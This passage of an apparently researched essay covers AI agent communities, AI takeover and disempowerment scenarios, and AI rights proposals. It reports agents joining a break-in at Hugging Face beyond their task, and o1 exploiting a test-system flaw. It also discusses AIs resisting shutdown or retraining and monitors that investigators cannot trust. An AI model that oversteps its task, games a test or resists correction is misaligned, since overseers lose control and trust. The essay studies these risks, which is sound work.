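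Agents also posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan. When the agent responsible for one shared file went silent, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The absent agent later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

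About 700 of the agents also took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which many of them recognised was outside their task.

### Readable messages, too many to read

The investigators could read the board, since it was in compressed English. At ten seconds each, the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would take about 175 hours to read, or a month of full-time work. But the messages made little sense to a reader who did not know what each agent was doing when it wrote them. That information was in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were three million tokens, one person reading full-time would need about a century to finish them.

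Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000. They received well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and sometimes wrong. "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, but until their third visit they thought it was a stage of some project. They never found out what one agent meant by "bind forge". They couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them, because other copies of Sol had taken part in the incident.

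Clark suggested in February that people would need AI translators to follow conversations between machines, and would have to make sure the translators stayed loyal to them. Six months later, investigators were already relying on such a translator and could not confirm that it was loyal.

### A culture of their own?

The board had several features of a culture. The agents developed customs that no person had chosen, and newcomers learned, improved and used them after their inventors had gone. But nearly all the content was familiar. Inboxes, vetoes, countdowns and digital signatures are standard in offices and on the internet. An agent that agreed to let another sacrifice its exercise asked whether it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games for a character that can't come back to life. A boarding school, where new pupils pick up slang and customs that outsiders don't know, is a better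 comparison than an alien civilisation.

The traditions were also fragile. On 6 July OpenAI had switched to a new copy of the software store, which erased an earlier message board. The agents had new boards running two days later. They can't have learned this from the erased messages, so the tendency must have come from the models themselves. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* notes that on Moltbook too, nothing agents say changes the underlying models. A human community's habits gradually change its members, but each new agent starts from the same training as the last, and whatever a group has added exists only in the text that agent can read.

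That could change if companies trained new models on such conversations. Clark has raised the possibility of using all of Moltbook as a training environment. New agents would then start with the group's customs in their weights. If training also rewarded successful cooperation, both partners would be learning at once, as Facebook's bots were when their English began to drift. A separate culture would be much more likely under those conditions.

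For now, people's failures to understand these agents are mostly of the mildest kinds. The 2017 codes had not been translated. People had not read most of the July board, and some of its words, such as "poisoned", had local meanings that outsiders hadn't learned but could pick up from a one-sentence explanation. No message from any of these groups is known to have required a concept that people can't acquire.

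Pierucci and colleagues argue that distinctions that exist only inside models might spread from agent to agent and could go unnoticed, because they would be only partly visible in the agents' words. They don't report a case. One observation from July is at least worth following up. The agents often seemed to understand messages immediately, even when the messages seemed to the investigators to lack essential context. This was probably because most of the agents were copies of one model working on similar exercises.

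Researchers could test that explanation by giving the same messages and background to a model from another company. If it understood them as well as the copies did, shared context would be enough to explain the agents' quick understanding. If it didn't, the researchers could reword the messages without changing their meaning and see whether the copies still understood them. A copy that could follow only the original wording would be responding to something an English reader had missed.

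## Whether machines would go their own way, and what would become of people

The agents on July's message board developed customs of their own, but only while working on exercises that OpenAI had set. The separation claim requires much more. To pursue its own course, an AI would need energy and hardware that people couldn't cut off, and some goal that working for people didn't serve. Writers on the subject expect very different outcomes:

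- *Departure*: the machines move to places where people don't live, probably in space.
- *Coexistence*: they run themselves, and people live alongside them as they live alongside nature.
- *Displacement*: they take the land, energy or sunlight that people need.
- *No separation*: they stay inside companies and governments, where people gradually lose influence.

### Leaving for space

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case that machines would go their own way in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and expected them to surpass people and spread through space. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined people living comfortably on Earth from taxes on automated companies, while machines beyond Earth developed without such restraints.

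Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur, gave more practical reasons in a 2015 blog post. He argued that species mostly come into conflict over resources they both need, and that machines and people need different resources. Polar cold is good for cooling computers, a vacuum is good for making electronics, and solar panels work best in strong, constant sunlight. Machines also don't age, so a journey of several hundred years would be no great obstacle to them.

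He is right about the sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in space can receive about 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, roughly five times the average at a sunny desert site. But computers are hard to cool in space, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than two square kilometres of radiating surface.

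*Would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, a reply to Svedic from World of Weird Things, points out that people control the energy and space an AI would need at first. An AI that refused to cooperate would therefore be more likely to end up in conflict with people than to leave quietly.

Commercial pressure also makes machines less likely to leave. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. The Pentagon in *Golem XIV* did much the same before its machines fell silent. So even if most AIs would rather leave, companies would keep replacing them until they had one that stayed.

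### Living beside machines as people live beside nature

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram expects a "civilization of AIs" to run much of the world's infrastructure in ways people can't readily understand. His reason is again computational irreducibility, which rules out shortcuts for predicting much of what the AIs do. People can't predict the weather far ahead either, but they build houses and store food so that most surprises don't matter much. He thinks people could adapt in the same way to an AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age.

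People have had a very long time to adapt to nature, as Wolfram acknowledges, and AIs are new. His comparison of AIs to nature is also weak because an AI that wanted something might look for gaps in whatever protected it, whereas hail doesn't look for gaps in a farmer's roof.

Wolfram also argues that no single AI could dominate all the others, because for any achievement, some possible program does better. He therefore expects an ecosystem of AIs to reach a rough balance eventually, though he worries about the current tendency to concentrate AI in a few systems. But a species can dominate without being best at everything. Cheetahs run faster than people and bats hear better, yet both depend on people to leave them somewhere to live. Even if AIs did balance one another, that balance might not include people.

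His most original suggestion is that separation could happen without any AI wanting it. People might agree on a constitution for AIs and let the machines run the world by it. Human legal systems can amend a law that has an effect nobody intended. A fully autonomous system would keep following its constitution because it could not recognise a bad result as a mistake, and people would have to adapt to it as they do to the laws of nature. Designers could reduce this danger by keeping the power to amend the rules, provided that people could still use that power once they depended on the system.

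### The price of Earth's sunlight

A machine that could leave Earth could also use the planet, and it would have good reason not to go far. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. The next star is 4.25 light years away, more than 42 years' travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A very advanced civilisation might therefore begin by building a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors around the Sun that catch nearly all of its light.

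Some optimists reply that the solar system is so big that superintelligent machines would have no use for Earth's small share. Yudkowsky accepts that the share is small. If r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr², out of a sphere of area 4πd²:

share = r² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the machines would lose very little by letting that light through. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for the same share of a $170 billion fortune, about $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. His whole fortune would cover only 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

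Sparing people would also take so little of an AI's resources that one that cared about them even a little would probably do it. Yudkowsky agrees that caring would be enough, but then the size of the solar system hardly matters, because people need little even of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of that sunlight. Feeding them would take a good deal more, since farms waste most of the light they receive. The more important question is whether the machines would care, and slight concern might not be enough if they could satisfy it by keeping a few thousand people in a zoo.

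They would also have to want all that energy. Yudkowsky argues that AI becomes tenacious because companies train it to solve harder and harder problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. But o1 only had to get one answer, and its persistence doesn't show that a machine would want ever more energy.

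Yudkowsky has a better argument for that. If training leaves an AI with a hundred miscellaneous goals, it takes only one that more energy can always serve a little better. Suppose each goal independently has a 1% chance of being like that. The chance that at least one is comes to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same calculation would apply to goals that favour keeping people alive, and one of those might be enough to spare Earth. But the two chances are probably not equal, because extra energy helps with a huge variety of goals, while keeping people alive and well is quite a specific one. Training machines on human writing and to be helpful to people makes such a goal more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

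### What trade can and can't guarantee

People might not need the machines to care about them if they had something to sell. The usual argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
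|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at making both but still saves an hour by trading.

The principle shows that trading with Sylvania is better than ignoring it, but not that trading is better than taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay, and many were killed for glue.

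Suppose a person's work is worth $20 a day to the machines, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $50 a day if used another way. The machines would gain at least $30 a day by taking the land and energy. But if the person owned the land and the machines respected this, the person could rent it out for $50 a day and live on the income, as long as food and shelter cost less than that. People's safety would then depend less on their skills than on their property rights, and on whether anyone could enforce them against a superintelligence.

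### Staying, while people lose influence

People could also lose control without any machine leaving, attacking or even wanting power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people. Voting and shopping help to keep it that way, but a less visible reason is that these systems can't run without human work and thought.
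2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more of that work, competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

Their best evidence for the third step comes from states that rely on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, but they still need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could remove that check too.

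People might not feel any poorer at first. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall from 100% to 2%. Most economic activity might then consist of "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals". In the worst case, machines would outbid people for land and energy, and some people couldn't afford necessities even though the world as a whole was very rich.

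In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It shows a society moving towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. People also respond to what they expect. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He argues that the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause social upheaval before any superintelligence exists.

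Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth. But resistance works only while people have some leverage, and a strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy in one area can increase dependence in another. For example, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would protect people from the market but make them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

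This outcome assumes the least about what machines want, because it could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. Machines would leave only if they had goals they could pursue better elsewhere, and they would displace people only if their goals had no natural stopping point and they cared too little about people.

### What incomprehensible thought would change

Lem suggests that a machine people can't understand would leave them. That may be true of a mind that wants to be understood. But a mathematician whose family can't follow her work still goes home to them, and an AI with a job might never want to discuss its thoughts at all.

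A machine could want Earth's sunlight for something as simple as calculating more digits of pi. Incomprehensible thought doesn't give it a reason to take that energy, but people would have less chance of stopping the machine in time if they couldn't follow its plans.

The connection with gradual loss of influence is much more direct, since people can't effectively criticise a decision they don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems drafting laws that suit machines better than human readers, so that citizens need an AI to tell them what they may do. Officials might also have to rely on one AI to review another's decision. None of this requires a concept that people can't learn, since even clear regulations would be too much to follow if they ran to a million pages and changed every night.

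The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He says clouds, trees and cats would still be there, but people would not understand finance, politics or science.

### Legal rights as a settlement

If people can't be sure of controlling advanced AI, they might try to give it a reason to remain peaceful. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

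At present an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

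Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Contracts allow a long series of small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer drug. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack. An attack would end the series, so both do better by continuing to trade.

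The result depends on how much each side values the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, attacking would pay better for a side that saw more than about a 20% chance each year of the arrangement collapsing. Larger gains from trade would make peace easier to maintain, but a government that might repeal the rights after the next election would make it harder.

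Trust matters too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides may still attack even when peace would be better for both, because a side that thinks the other will probably attack does better by attacking. People who can't read an AI's reasoning would find it harder to rule out an attack, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and unrestricted copying, since either could quickly upset the balance of power.

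The settlement would fail if people had nothing left to offer. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time, perhaps indefinitely, but they accept that this might not last. They also show why an overwhelmingly strong AI would have little reason to bargain. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40%, so both would gain from a deal that avoided war and shared out the 20% it would have destroyed. An AI that was certain to win without destroying any resources could expect 100%, so no deal could offer it more.

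*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computers they need. It argues that the AIs would keep the agreement because it would also protect them from one another. But machines strong enough to threaten each other might set up their own system of protection that leaves people out.

Critics of AI rights, including Harari and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, worry that such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would allow an off-switch even if a future AI counted as a person with a right to continued existence. Suspending an AI while keeping its weights and current state is reversible, so they compare it to quarantine or detention before trial rather than execution. Deleting the AI would be much harder to justify.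 They do not propose rights for present systems, and they describe their work as a plan B in case nobody prevents the development of AIs that might qualify for rights.

The comparison with quarantine is weaker when nobody can understand the AI. Doctors can test whether a patient is still infectious. If safety reviewers could never tell whether a suspended AI had become safe, they might never let it run again. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI could do the reviewing, but this would help only if people could check the trusted AI.

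### Whether replacement would be acceptable

Some people would not regard the end of humanity as a disaster if something better followed. Moravec's description of machines as children supports this view, because parents generally hope their children will outlive and surpass them. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that asks whether it would be a meaningful death for humanity to be "replaced by something smarter". The review takes its favourite argument for building superintelligence from that question. In its strongest form, the argument is that intelligence, knowledge and happiness are valuable wherever they occur, and that preferring the human kind is prejudice.

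Someone can accept this and still object to machines replacing people. Children don't usually have to kill their parents to surpass them, and most living people have not agreed to die for their successors. A smarter machine is also not necessarily a better one. It might be superb at mathematics and experience nothing, or spend the whole galaxy's energy on something worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that minds from Earth, including superhuman ones, will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to building superhuman minds before anyone knows how to make them care about either.

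If people could not understand the machines' thinking, it would be harder to defend letting machines replace them. A medieval farmer would have understood little of modern science, but could have recognised that people with enough to eat and healthy children were living well. If people could recognise nothing good in the machines' lives, anyone who approved of the replacement would be doing so on trust, because those lives might be wonderful or empty and people could not tell which.

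### The quarrel of November 2026

The leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November about how much should remain under human control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article also quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in a February interview that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. An old Anthropic slide described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

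Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that his team aims to work out how a free society could be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency.

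Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if that meant less efficiency or security. He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

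These executives all publicly oppose handing government over to AI, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without people. They disagree about AI that stays within human society rather than AI that leaves it.

Amodei's distinction is sensible for a single car or drug, but it becomes less clear as the tasks add up. Deciding whether one family gets a mortgage is a task, but an AI that decides every mortgage application in a country also determines who can buy a home, which towns grow and how much risk the banks take, even if no parliament voted to let it govern. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of accumulation, which a promise never to hand over government wouldn't prevent.
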